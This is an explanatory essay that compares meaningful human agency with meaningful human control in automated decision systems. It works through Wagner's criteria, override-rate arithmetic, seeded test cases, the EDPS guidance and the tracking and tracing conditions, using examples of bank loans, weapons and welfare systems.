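# Meaningful human agency and meaningful human control: how to test an automated decision system against each, and when each applies

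## Two standards for the human part in automated decisions

Many organisations let software prepare a decision and leave a person to approve it. For example, a bank might use a program to assess loan applications. The program recommends refusing a woman's application, and a clerk glances at the recommendation and clicks to confirm it. The bank then tells her that a member of staff decided her case. That is true in a sense, but it is unclear how much of the decision any person made.

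*Meaningful human agency* requires that the clerk had the time, knowledge, information and authority to grant the loan if he thought the program was wrong. *Meaningful human control* requires that the bank's whole arrangement of program, clerk and lending rules would have produced a different decision if there had been a good reason for one, and that somebody who designed or runs it understands it well enough to answer for it. A bank can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it could run an excellent program that several people understand thoroughly but give the clerk no say.

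Meaningful human agency is the operator's real ability to decide the individual case. Wagner judges it by seven criteria in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019). Meaningful human control is a property of the whole system. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a system has this property when it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts (tracking) and its results can be traced back to at least one person who understands the system and can answer for it (tracing).

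The *operator* is the person who handles the case or supervises the machine, here the clerk. The *affected person* here is the applicant. The *automated decision system* is all the software, people, rules and organisation that together produce the decision. It need not contain artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also counts programs that follow fixed rules. The guide comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.

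### People in the loop and on the loop

People usually describe the human part by where the person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses and acts. A human *in the loop* must authorize an action before the system takes it. A human *on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can step in. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons this way and added a third class, *out of the loop*, for weapons that select targets and fire with no human input.

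Civilian usage is much the same. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes a human in the loop as someone who validates or corrects the AI's suggestions before they take effect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a human on the loop as mainly a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary. So the loan clerk is in the loop, and a driver supervising a self-steering car is on it. Sometimes the person comes in only afterwards. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, points out that under the EU's Digital Services Act a platform may moderate a post automatically, with qualified staff entering the process only after that first decision.

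These labels specify when a person acts, but not what the person can do at that moment. The C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has an operator with a veto, who therefore counts as on the loop. Peter W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, put the time for using that veto at half a second, and added that few operators want to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. Human Rights Watch allowed for such cases by defining a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent.

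A human in the loop can have just as little to do with the outcome. Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law, described a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, without any other information (*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, 2013). Later writers have often repeated the example, in which no weapon fires without a human command but nobody judges whether the target is lawful.

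Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that a person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the morally more important ones, or may have too little information or too few options to influence it sensibly. Both problems can affect the loan clerk. He can click "grant" instead of "refuse", but he cannot change the income threshold that the bank's risk department wrote into the program. And if his screen shows only a score, he cannot tell whether the program has matched the applicant to somebody else with the same name.

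Adding a person may even make things worse. The EDPS, quoting work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, warns that a mixed system can combine human slowness and bias with the algorithm's inflexibility. More human control is not always better, either. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, remark that drunk driving would be no problem for a self-driving car. A bank therefore shows very little by showing that its loan process includes a clerk, though none of this is an argument against having one. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) likewise says that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design and on what happens in practice.

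### Automation bias and the responsibility gap

Even if the clerk has the full file, an hour to read it and the authority to say no, he may still go along with the program. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The EDPS reports a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. Both experienced and inexperienced readers were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The EDPS also cites police officers in Durham, England, who frequently followed a program's rating of how likely a suspect was to reoffend. This is weaker evidence of automation bias, because the officers may have agreed with the program often because it was often right. The radiology study shows people making more errors when the machine was wrong, even though they had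 the image in front of them.

An operator may confirm an error out of fear rather than bias, though the two can look alike from outside. He spots the error but expects trouble if he overrides the machine and it turns out to have been right. He needs his employer's backing more than he needs training. For bias, the EDPS suggests showing operators the confidence level of each prediction and teaching them where the program tends to fail.

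A *responsibility gap* arises when a harm occurs and no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias for the term, and Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, for the related phrase "accountability vacuum". Human Rights Watch considered who could be held liable for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. It thought it difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and the robot itself cannot be punished. A similar gap arises in the loan case, where the clerk could not see the error, the programmer never saw the applicant, and the manager who bought the program relied on the supplier's assurances.

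Compensation does not close such a gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The bank may therefore owe the applicant money even though nobody there deserves blame. Abbink and colleagues use the term more loosely, for situations where it is inherently difficult to attribute responsibility to anyone. This includes cases where a responsible person exists but outsiders cannot identify them.

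### Where the two terms come from

*Meaningful human control* came out of a dispute about British weapons policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and held that this could be entirely legal if the system assessed the laws of war properly. In April 2013 the group Article 36 compared the two positions in *Killer Robots*. It argued that a bare promise of human control was too weak, since a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission.

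Article 36's original version of meaningful human control called instead for control over *individual attacks*, which keeps a person quite closely involved in every use of force. At a minimum, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the effects of the weapon. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

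The idea reached the United Nations within months. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states that belong to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed in November 2013 to hold an experts' meeting on autonomous weapons the following May. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that many states at that meeting welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it. The paper credits Article 36 with coining the term. Part of the principle's appeal was that it demanded less than a ban. Abbink and colleagues explain that a state could accept it and still keep some autonomous functions in its weapons, provided people could control them.

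States and experts meant different things by meaningful human control. UNIDIR found that some took it to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, especially the decision to attack a given target. Others thought that good design and reliable, predictable behaviour could give enough control without a human in the loop for each attack. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are closer to the design view. In 2018 they argued that policy-makers and engineers still lacked a detailed theory of the concept, and proposed one that allows a highly autonomous system to remain under human control. They intended it for self-driving cars as well as weapons. The term has since spread to decision-support software and care robots, and Abbink and colleagues, including both philosophers, still call its precise meaning an open question.

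*Meaningful human agency* has a shorter history. Wagner, writing about human rights and the architecture of the internet, was concerned about a loophole in European data protection law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. A company can try to escape those restrictions by putting a person at the end of the process, even if that person only rubber-stamps the software's output. Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for systems that are in effect automated although a human formally approves their outputs. His examples are the drivers of partly self-driving cars, police officers who search air passengers on a program's suggestion, and the contract workers who moderate content for Facebook. The driver and the police officer are personally liable for results over which they have little power. Wagner feared that operators would be held legally responsible too easily, while writers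 on weapons feared that nobody would be.

He mentions meaningful human control only in a note, as a related concept that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed in a military context, outside the civilian scope of his article. The two standards therefore developed separately.

Wagner's term is also the less settled one. He defines quasi-automation and leaves meaningful agency to be understood as its opposite. He also uses "agency" as the name of his seventh criterion, which is the authority to change a decision and the regular use of that authority. A later editorial, *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025), applies "meaningful" to "human input" instead. The EDPS speaks of meaningful *oversight* and defines involvement as meaningful if it improves the quality of the decisions. Wagner's criteria don't require good results, so a clerk with plenty of time, a full file and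 real authority can have agency even if he decides badly.

### What "human agency" refers to

Agency means the operator's power to decide, both in Wagner's standard and in the comparison with meaningful human control. The EDPS uses the word in much the same way when it discusses the grades an algorithm gave British school-leavers in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS describes this as a lack of human agency.

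The same words often refer to the affected person's power over their life. A refusal reduces the loan applicant's agency in this sense whether a program or a thoughtful clerk refuses her, so her loss of agency does not show whether the clerk decided anything. Psychologists also study the *sense of agency*, the feeling of having caused an outcome. A clerk may have that feeling each time he clicks and be mistaken, because the bank would have sent the refusal anyway.

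European policy documents use the phrase even more broadly. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI list "human agency and oversight" as one of seven requirements. Under it, AI systems should empower people to make informed decisions and should have proper oversight, for which the guidelines recommend arrangements such as a human in the loop or on the loop. The first demand is mostly about people like the applicant and the second about people like the clerk. A bank could help applicants a good deal with clear notices and honest explanations even if its clerks could not change any decisions.

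## Testing whether the operator has meaningful agency

Wagner wrote his seven criteria to expose quasi-automation, so most of them describe warning signs. For example, the less time a loan clerk has for each application, the more likely the program is to make the decision in practice. Wagner sets no thresholds, such as a minimum number of minutes or overrides. He also doesn't weight the criteria, which leaves open whether plenty of time can make up for poor training.

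An assessor therefore can't add the seven factors up into a score. They also don't all matter in the same way. A clerk with no authority can't change a refusal however long he has, and a clerk with authority but no file has nothing to base a different decision on. It makes sense to treat a complete lack of any one of time, competence, information or authority as enough to show that the operator doesn't have meaningful agency. Liability, support and adaptation are less direct evidence, since a clerk could get no support and still decide his cases.

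### The three cases behind the criteria

Wagner drew the criteria from three cases. He published in 2019, and his figures describe the technology and workplaces of that time.

One case was the partly self-driving car. Research that Wagner cites found that a driver needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control after the car has been driving itself, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. If an emergency leaves less than 10 seconds, the driver can do very little. Most drivers also had no training in taking over and found the car's errors hard to predict. The car tended to misidentify objects, whereas people tend to crash because their attention lapses.

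In another case, a program combined airline booking records with other data, such as social media posts, to estimate how likely each passenger was to be a criminal. Police officers then decided whom to search. Frontex, the EU's border agency, reported that border guards had on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller was legitimate. That figure is for ordinary border checks, and Wagner only infers that guards would have little more time to assess a program's output. His claim that officers would hardly ever ignore an alert is also fairly weakly supported, since it rests partly on conversations with people who knew the system. But he gives a good reason to believe it. The police used searches to test the program, so even a search that found nothing gave them useful data.

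Some of these officers could adjust the program afterwards, for instance by adding whether a passenger had paid in cash. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *systemic oversight*, as opposed to *real-time oversight* of single outputs. Systemic oversight may improve the program, but it gives an officer no say over the passenger in front of him.

Facebook's contract moderators had a few seconds for each item. Some worked in the Philippines, where they handled thousands of cases a day for a few dollars an hour. An algorithm chose what they saw, based on things like the number and type of complaints, their urgency, press coverage, and whether a complaint came from a judge or the police. According to anecdotal reports, dozens of users had to complain before anyone at Facebook looked at a post. Another algorithm then checked the moderators' answers for consistency.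 More time per item would not have given moderators any say over posts that never reached the queue.

### Time and qualification

An assessor should compare the time an operator has for a case with the time the case needs. In an example from the EDPS, checking that a photograph shows somebody driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. A bank could find out how long its applications need by having experienced staff decide some of them without the program. It could then compare those times with the program's log, which records when the clerk opened each file and when he clicked.

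Average time per case can mislead, so it is better to look at how long operators spend on the difficult cases and whether their caseload would let them spend longer. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each of 24 simple applications and 21 minutes on one hard one averages a minute per application, the same as a clerk who spends exactly a minute on every application, including the hard one.

The warning sign that an operator is unqualified is little ability to do the particular task. Job descriptions and training records are weak evidence of ability, because a clerk may know a lot about lending and nothing about how the program goes wrong. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a program that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. An assessor could test the clerk by giving him old applications that the program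 got wrong and seeing whether he can explain why.

### Liability

To assess liability, an assessor needs to establish who would pay, lose their job or face prosecution after a bad decision. The evidence is in employment contracts, disciplinary rules, agreements with the software supplier, and what happened after earlier mistakes. Contracts matter especially now. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and human oversight, notes that the EU has postponed many of its duties for high-risk AI to December 2027, and argues that until then contracts will settle whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

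Wagner treats high liability for the operator as a warning sign, because an organisation may be employing the person mainly to take the blame. In his border case, no legal framework made the software's developers liable alongside the officers. Madeleine Elish, quoted by the EDPS, calls such an operator a *moral crumple zone*, because the person takes the blame and protects the technology.

But Wagner also writes that people with more agency should accept more liability, so high liability seems to be a sign of both a sham decision-maker and a genuine one. Suppose a senior credit officer may lend to anyone she likes and is liable for her bad loans, while a junior clerk confirms whatever the program recommends and is liable for nothing. An assessor who looked only at liability would judge the officer to be closer to quasi-automation than the clerk, which is clearly wrong.

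The two claims are compatible if the warning is about a mismatch between liability and agency. "More agency, more liability" is about how organisations and courts *should* distribute liability. High liability is a sign of a problem when the operator has little time, information or authority. The assessor should therefore look at the other six criteria first, then compare the result with the operator's liability. High liability is fine for the senior officer, who also has a lot of agency, but a clerk with high liability and no power is a scapegoat.

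But low liability is not evidence of agency, because the bank could promise never to blame the clerk and still give him no say. This reading departs slightly from Wagner's wording, in which any increase in liability makes quasi-automation more likely. It fits better with his conclusion, where he says nobody should expect people with little agency to bear high liability.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that a person is morally responsible for something if they had the power to affect it, knew enough about the situation and were in control of their own actions. An operator needs roughly the same things for agency, so the more agency an operator has, the more moral responsibility they should bear. Sterz and colleagues warn that legal responsibility may follow other rules, so an operator can be liable for an outcome they could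 not have prevented.

Asking operators whether they feel responsible is a poor substitute for checking what they can do. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. Feelings may therefore reflect real power to some extent, but a clerk who has clicked "confirm" for years may feel responsible for decisions he never influenced.

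Liability can also change how operators behave. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who expect to explain themselves may pay more attention, but may also stop overriding the system if only overrides require a report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring operators to give a reason when they agree with it as well as when they disagree. Wagner recommends learning from aviation, where a 2014 EU regulation calls for a "just culture", in which organisations don't punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but don't tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. A bank with such a culture would hold the clerk to account for never opening the file, but not for an error that his screen concealed.

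### Support, adaptation and access to information

Some operators need support to keep doing the job. Content moderators, for instance, must concentrate for long periods and look at very disturbing material. Wagner counts psychological and social support as a sign against quasi-automation. Evidence of support would include breaks, staff turnover, sick leave, and whether people use the counselling on offer. The EDPS adds stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours. But support can't create agency by itself, since a well-supported moderator with three seconds per post still decides very little.

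Adaptation concerns whether the system adapts to the operator or the operator has to adapt to the system. It is a warning sign when the operator does more of the adapting. The easiest way to test this is probably to watch people work and see whether the clerk can pause the queue, ask the applicant for another document, or record a reason for which the program has no field. Sterz and colleagues' examples of adaptation are slowing down the system's outputs and displaying additional information. Wagner also discusses an "ethical knob" that would let a driver set in advance how selfishly or altruistically a self-driving car should behave. The knob would give the driver more influence over the car, but he notes that it would also keep liability focused on the driver.

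Wagner requires that operators have access to all the information relevant to the correct decision. An assessor can compare the clerk's screen with the complete file and look for facts missing from the screen that would have changed the outcome. The comparison should cover both the program's input data and its result, since a plausible score may have been calculated from another person's debts.

Gaube and colleagues separate three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant signs are available, people notice them, and people interpret them correctly. If the bank puts the applicant's real income on page 40 of an attachment, the information is available but the clerk will probably miss it. If the screen shows "risk 0.62" in large red figures, he will notice it but may not know what it means. Explanations don't always solve this. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose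 treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

### Authority that the operator regularly uses

Wagner's last criterion requires operators to have authority and to use it regularly. If they nearly always agree with the machine, he thinks they very likely lack sufficient agency.

Checking whether an operator has authority means looking at practice as well as written rules. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. The rules allowed client advisers to override the program's choice. But according to the EDPS, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

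An assessor should ask what happened to people who overrode the system, including whether a manager reversed their decision or mentioned it in their annual review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that overriding should not harm an employee's career, even where the employer measures how many cases each person gets through. The assessor should also compare how much effort each choice takes. If confirming a refusal takes one click and reversing it takes a two-page form and a manager's signature, the clerk has the authority to reverse it but will use that authority less than he should. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that make no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work.

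### What an override rate can and cannot show

Most systems can count overrides, so regular use looks like the easiest of Wagner's criteria to measure, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing how often the machine is wrong.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A fairly careful reviewer catches 60% of the errors, which is 30 overrides. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds another 19, for a total of about 49. A colleague who makes only 3 overrides has let at least 47 of the 50 errors through, even if all of his overrides were right. The careful reviewer's total would typically vary by only five or six from one batch to the next, so luck is not a plausible explanation for his 3 overrides, which suggest rubber-stamping.

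Now suppose the program improves until only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong. The same reviewer, working just as carefully, has a 60% chance of catching that error and wrongly overturns about 20 of the 999 correct recommendations. She makes about 21 overrides, nearly all of them mistaken.

In general, if *e* is the share of wrong recommendations, *h* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct ones that she wrongly overturns, the expected override rate is *he* + *f*(1 − *e*). An assessor who knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. Very different reviewers can produce the same number:

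| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct ones overturned | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (catches 60%, wrongly overturns 2%) | 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Overrides 4.9% of cases at random | 50 | about 2 | about 47 | 49 |
| Careful (catches 60%, wrongly overturns 2%) | 1 | 0 or 1 | about 20 | about 21 |
| Excellent (catches all, wrongly overturns 0.2%) | 1 | 1 | about 2 | 3 |
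| Rubber-stamps nearly everything | 50 | at most 3 | 0 or more | 3 |

A reviewer who overrides at random seems to meet Wagner's requirement of regular use of the power to override as well as a careful reviewer does. She often changes decisions, but her overrides have nothing to do with the cases. An excellent reviewer fails the requirement because she almost never needs to disagree.

The same figures show that review improves the results only when the program is wrong often enough. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the careful reviewer misses 20 of them and adds 19 new mistakes, leaving 39 wrong decisions instead of 50. If only one is wrong, she leaves about 20 wrong decisions instead of one. If both types of mistake are equally bad, she does more good than harm only when the program is wrong in more than about 32 cases per 1,000. She has the same authority and exercises it in the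 same way whether the error rate is above or below that level, so an override rate is evidence of whether people use their power, but little evidence of whether they use it well.

A real example is VioGén, a Spanish program that estimates the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That is about 50 overrides per 1,000, almost exactly as many as the careful reviewer makes when 5% of recommendations are wrong, so the rate alone doesn't show that the officers were rubber-stamping. The EDPS says that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about how independent the officers' judgment is. To settle this, one would have to know how often VioGén was wrong and whether the officers departed from it in the right cases.

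The assessor needs to examine cases where clerks accepted the program's recommendation as well as cases where they overrode it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. The bank could draw 200 applications at random and have experienced lenders decide them without seeing the program's recommendation. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the sample should contain about ten errors, and the bank can check how its clerks handled them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and calls for reviews of individual cases alongside the numbers.

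An override rate also depends on both how well a person can detect errors and how ready they are to report one, given what they have noticed. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) distinguishes the two using signal detection theory, a theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. The first is called *sensitivity* and the second *response bias*. A clerk who can't recognise errors lacks sensitivity, while one who recognises them but is afraid to override has a response bias towards agreeing, and both would have a low override rate in the log.

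Setting a minimum number of overrides would be a mistake. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override outputs just to feel needed, and a quota would give everyone else a reason to make unnecessary overrides too.

### What seeded test cases add

A more direct method is to insert cases for which the assessor knows the right answer. Airport security uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection. The software adds fictional threat items to X-ray images at unpredictable times and gives the screener immediate feedback on whether they spotted the item. The EDPS recommends this sort of technique for keeping operators alert, but assessors can also use it as a test.

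The bank could write fictional applications in which the program has made a mistake, such as confusing the applicant with somebody of the same name, and mix them into the clerk's normal work. If he catches 60 out of 100, his catch rate is about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. With 20 cases the margin would be more than 20 points, too wide to be very useful. The bank should also include some fictional applications on which the program is right, because otherwise a clerk who overturned everything would get a perfect score. Mistaken overrides are rare, though, so checking a sample of the clerk's real overrides will probably reveal more about them.

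Seeded cases can also help separate a failure to notice from a failure to act. For tasks that aren't urgent, the EDPS suggests that operators record their own decision before seeing the program's. Suppose the clerk writes "grant", then sees that the program recommends refusal and confirms it. Either the recommendation changed his mind or he didn't dare to disagree, and an assessor can ask him which. If he wrote "refuse" at the start, he missed the problem before seeing the recommendation.

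An assessor who seeds cases with errors can only insert the kinds he has thought of, and invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Regular testing also keeps people more alert, so the results may overstate how well an operator performs without it. And a clerk may override the system in a case he suspects is a test, but be too afraid of his manager to do so in a real one. Seeded cases are good evidence of competence, attention and usable information, but weaker evidence of authority. To judge authority, the assessor also needs to know how the organisation treats real overrides.

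### What two later lists add and leave out

Sterz and colleagues start from a different question. They consider when human oversight is effective, by which they mean that it reduces risks. They propose four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
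- *Self-control*: the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which requires a clear head and sustained attention.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

They accept that effectiveness comes in degrees and that different contexts need different amounts of it, but leave open how much is enough. So they provide no thresholds either. Most of Wagner's criteria reappear as things that help or hinder one of the four conditions:

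| Wagner's criterion | Sterz and colleagues | EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time pressure reduces epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power | Enough time for the type of decision |
| Qualification | Not a separate condition, but helps with the others | Expertise in the field, and training that includes system failures |
| Liability | Not a condition; accountability can help or hinder | No scapegoating of operators |
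| Support | Good job design helps self-control, and exhaustion harms it | Stable, healthy and fair working conditions |
| Adaptation | An adaptable system can improve epistemic access | An interface suited to human reaction times and mental load |
| Access to information | Epistemic access | Relevant information, confidence levels and explanations |
| Authority, regularly used | Causal power, with no demand for regular use | Means to override, and no fear of the consequences |
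| Not on Wagner's list | Fitting intentions; attention as part of self-control | Fitting intentions, external audits, feedback from affected persons |

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave qualification out of the four conditions. They argue that being competent roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the conditions already cover. Dropping regular use as a condition is an improvement for systems that are rarely wrong, because the excellent reviewer with 3 overrides can then count as effective. However, it also leaves assessors without something that is easy to count.

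Fitting intentions are the most important addition. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a program for university admissions and deliberately overturns high rankings for people of colour. He may have plenty of time, full information and real authority, and he overrides the program regularly, so he has agency by Wagner's criteria. But his oversight is ineffective because he increases the risk he is there to reduce. An assessor therefore has to consider intentions when testing whether the person protects applicants, but not when testing only whether a person decided the case.

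Intentions are hard to observe, and organisations influence them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but argues that more motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. Conflicting roles also affect intentions. A recruiter whose employer wants the highest-scoring candidates may be reluctant to correct a program that scores some people unfairly.

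In its September 2025 guidance, the EDPS cites Wagner on quasi-automation and adopts the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override when appropriate. This overlaps heavily with its condition that the system must provide a means of overriding. The change also removes attention from the list. A safety driver who can't keep her mind on an empty road has the power to brake, but she lacks self-control in the sense Sterz and colleagues intend. The EDPS does deal with attention elsewhere, for instance by recommending short tasks that check whether operators are still following what the system is doing.

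The main contribution of the EDPS guidance is to make the organisation responsible for creating these conditions. It calls for regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system. If operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and apply effective oversight accordingly. The EDPS also recommends that a second person check critical decisions. That may catch more errors, but when Gaube and colleagues applied their own framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two overseers. The EDPS states that its guidance is not a legal interpretation, so a bank that follows it can't assume that its clerks' involvement is meaningful in the legal sense.

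One of its examples shows how hard it is to separate intentions from working conditions. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system called Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed notices without a proper review. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, because staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system. But an employee who wanted to protect claimants might have done the same if careful review meant missing the target. On Wagner's list, the failure would come under time and authority.

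## Testing whether a system is under meaningful human control

An assessor testing for meaningful human control has to examine the bank's program, clerk and lending rules as a whole. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived the two conditions for this control, tracking and tracing, from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published that theory in 1998. They belong to a tradition which holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have outside causes, such as genes or upbringing. They argue that a person is responsible for an action only if they have *guidance control* over it, which means that the mechanism behind the action (roughly, the mental process that led to the decision) must respond to reasons and must be the person's own.

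A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it can recognise strong reasons for or against an action and get the person to act on them. Suppose an agoraphobe sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He accepts that he ought to help, but his phobia makes it extremely hard for him to leave the house. He has an excuse, because the mechanism that keeps him indoors barely responds to reasons. How responsive it is depends on how it would behave in other circumstances, including ones he couldn't bring about.

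A mechanism is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for them, and they must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons quite well, but the reasons are somebody else's.

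Fischer and Ravizza mainly had in mind mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include machines and other people. If a bank makes decisions through a program and a clerk, both are part of the mechanism by which its managers act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the two conditions on the mechanism accordingly, calling the requirement that it respond to reasons "tracking" and the requirement that it be the agent's own "tracing".

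### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to say more exactly what it means to respond to something. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and justified belief can fail to be knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. While you make coffee, rain stops the match and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. After the rain he does win. Your belief was true and justified, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

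Nozick therefore requires four things for a person S to know a proposition P:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The tennis fan fails condition 3. Conditions 3 and 4 are *subjunctive* conditionals, meaning they concern what would happen in other circumstances. The "if–then" of elementary logic would be too weak. It counts as true whenever the "if" part is false, so every true belief would automatically meet condition 3.

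Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the last two conditions to a method, M, that a military agent uses to find out whether there are children at a target:

- If there were children at the target and the agent used M, M would indicate that there were children.
- If there were no children at the target and the agent used M, M would not indicate that there were.

Tracking also requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons might change, and the system would then have to act differently. In the bank example, one relevant fact is whether the applicant can afford the repayments, and one relevant reason is the bank's policy of lending to people who can. The arrangement would have to produce a different decision if she could not afford the loan,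 and different decisions if the bank adopted a more cautious policy.

A system can give the right answers and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier, from work by Ribeiro and colleagues, that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures correctly by checking for snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow and the husky pictures did not, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

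Suppose somebody tests this classifier on 50 wolves in snow and 50 huskies on grass, and it gets all 100 right. If the tester then swaps the backgrounds, it gets all 100 wrong. To track the difference between the animals, it would have to label them correctly across many backgrounds. High accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of tracking, particularly when the feature that matters usually occurs with one that doesn't. A lending program might do well on past applications by relying on postcodes, and then refuse a woman with a good income because of her postcode.

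Tracking requires a system to respond only to the reasons relevant to its use. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a self-driving car should follow all the traffic rules and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of them. It doesn't have to respond to the laws of war. Designers can improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a separate lane where it never meets any.

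### Tracing

Philosophers use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. He may be too drunk at the time of the crash to meet the conditions for responsibility, but he met them earlier, when he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing from one person's earlier and later actions to cases involving many people and machines.

They require at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who meets both parts of the condition:

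- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise them for those effects because of their role.

In their example of a failure, the programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits well but don't feel responsible for how anyone uses it, because they assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders know that those decisions are theirs, but they have too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate it. Nobody intends to misuse the weapon, and all the necessary knowledge exists somewhere in the chain. But no single person understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap and the weapon is not under meaningful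 human control.

The same thing could easily happen in the bank. The supplier's engineers know the program sometimes confuses people who share a name, and they assume that bank staff check for this. The head of lending knows she answers for refusals, but she thinks the program identifies people reliably. Telling her about the fault would give her both kinds of understanding, but the bank would still have to fix the fault for its decisions to track the facts.

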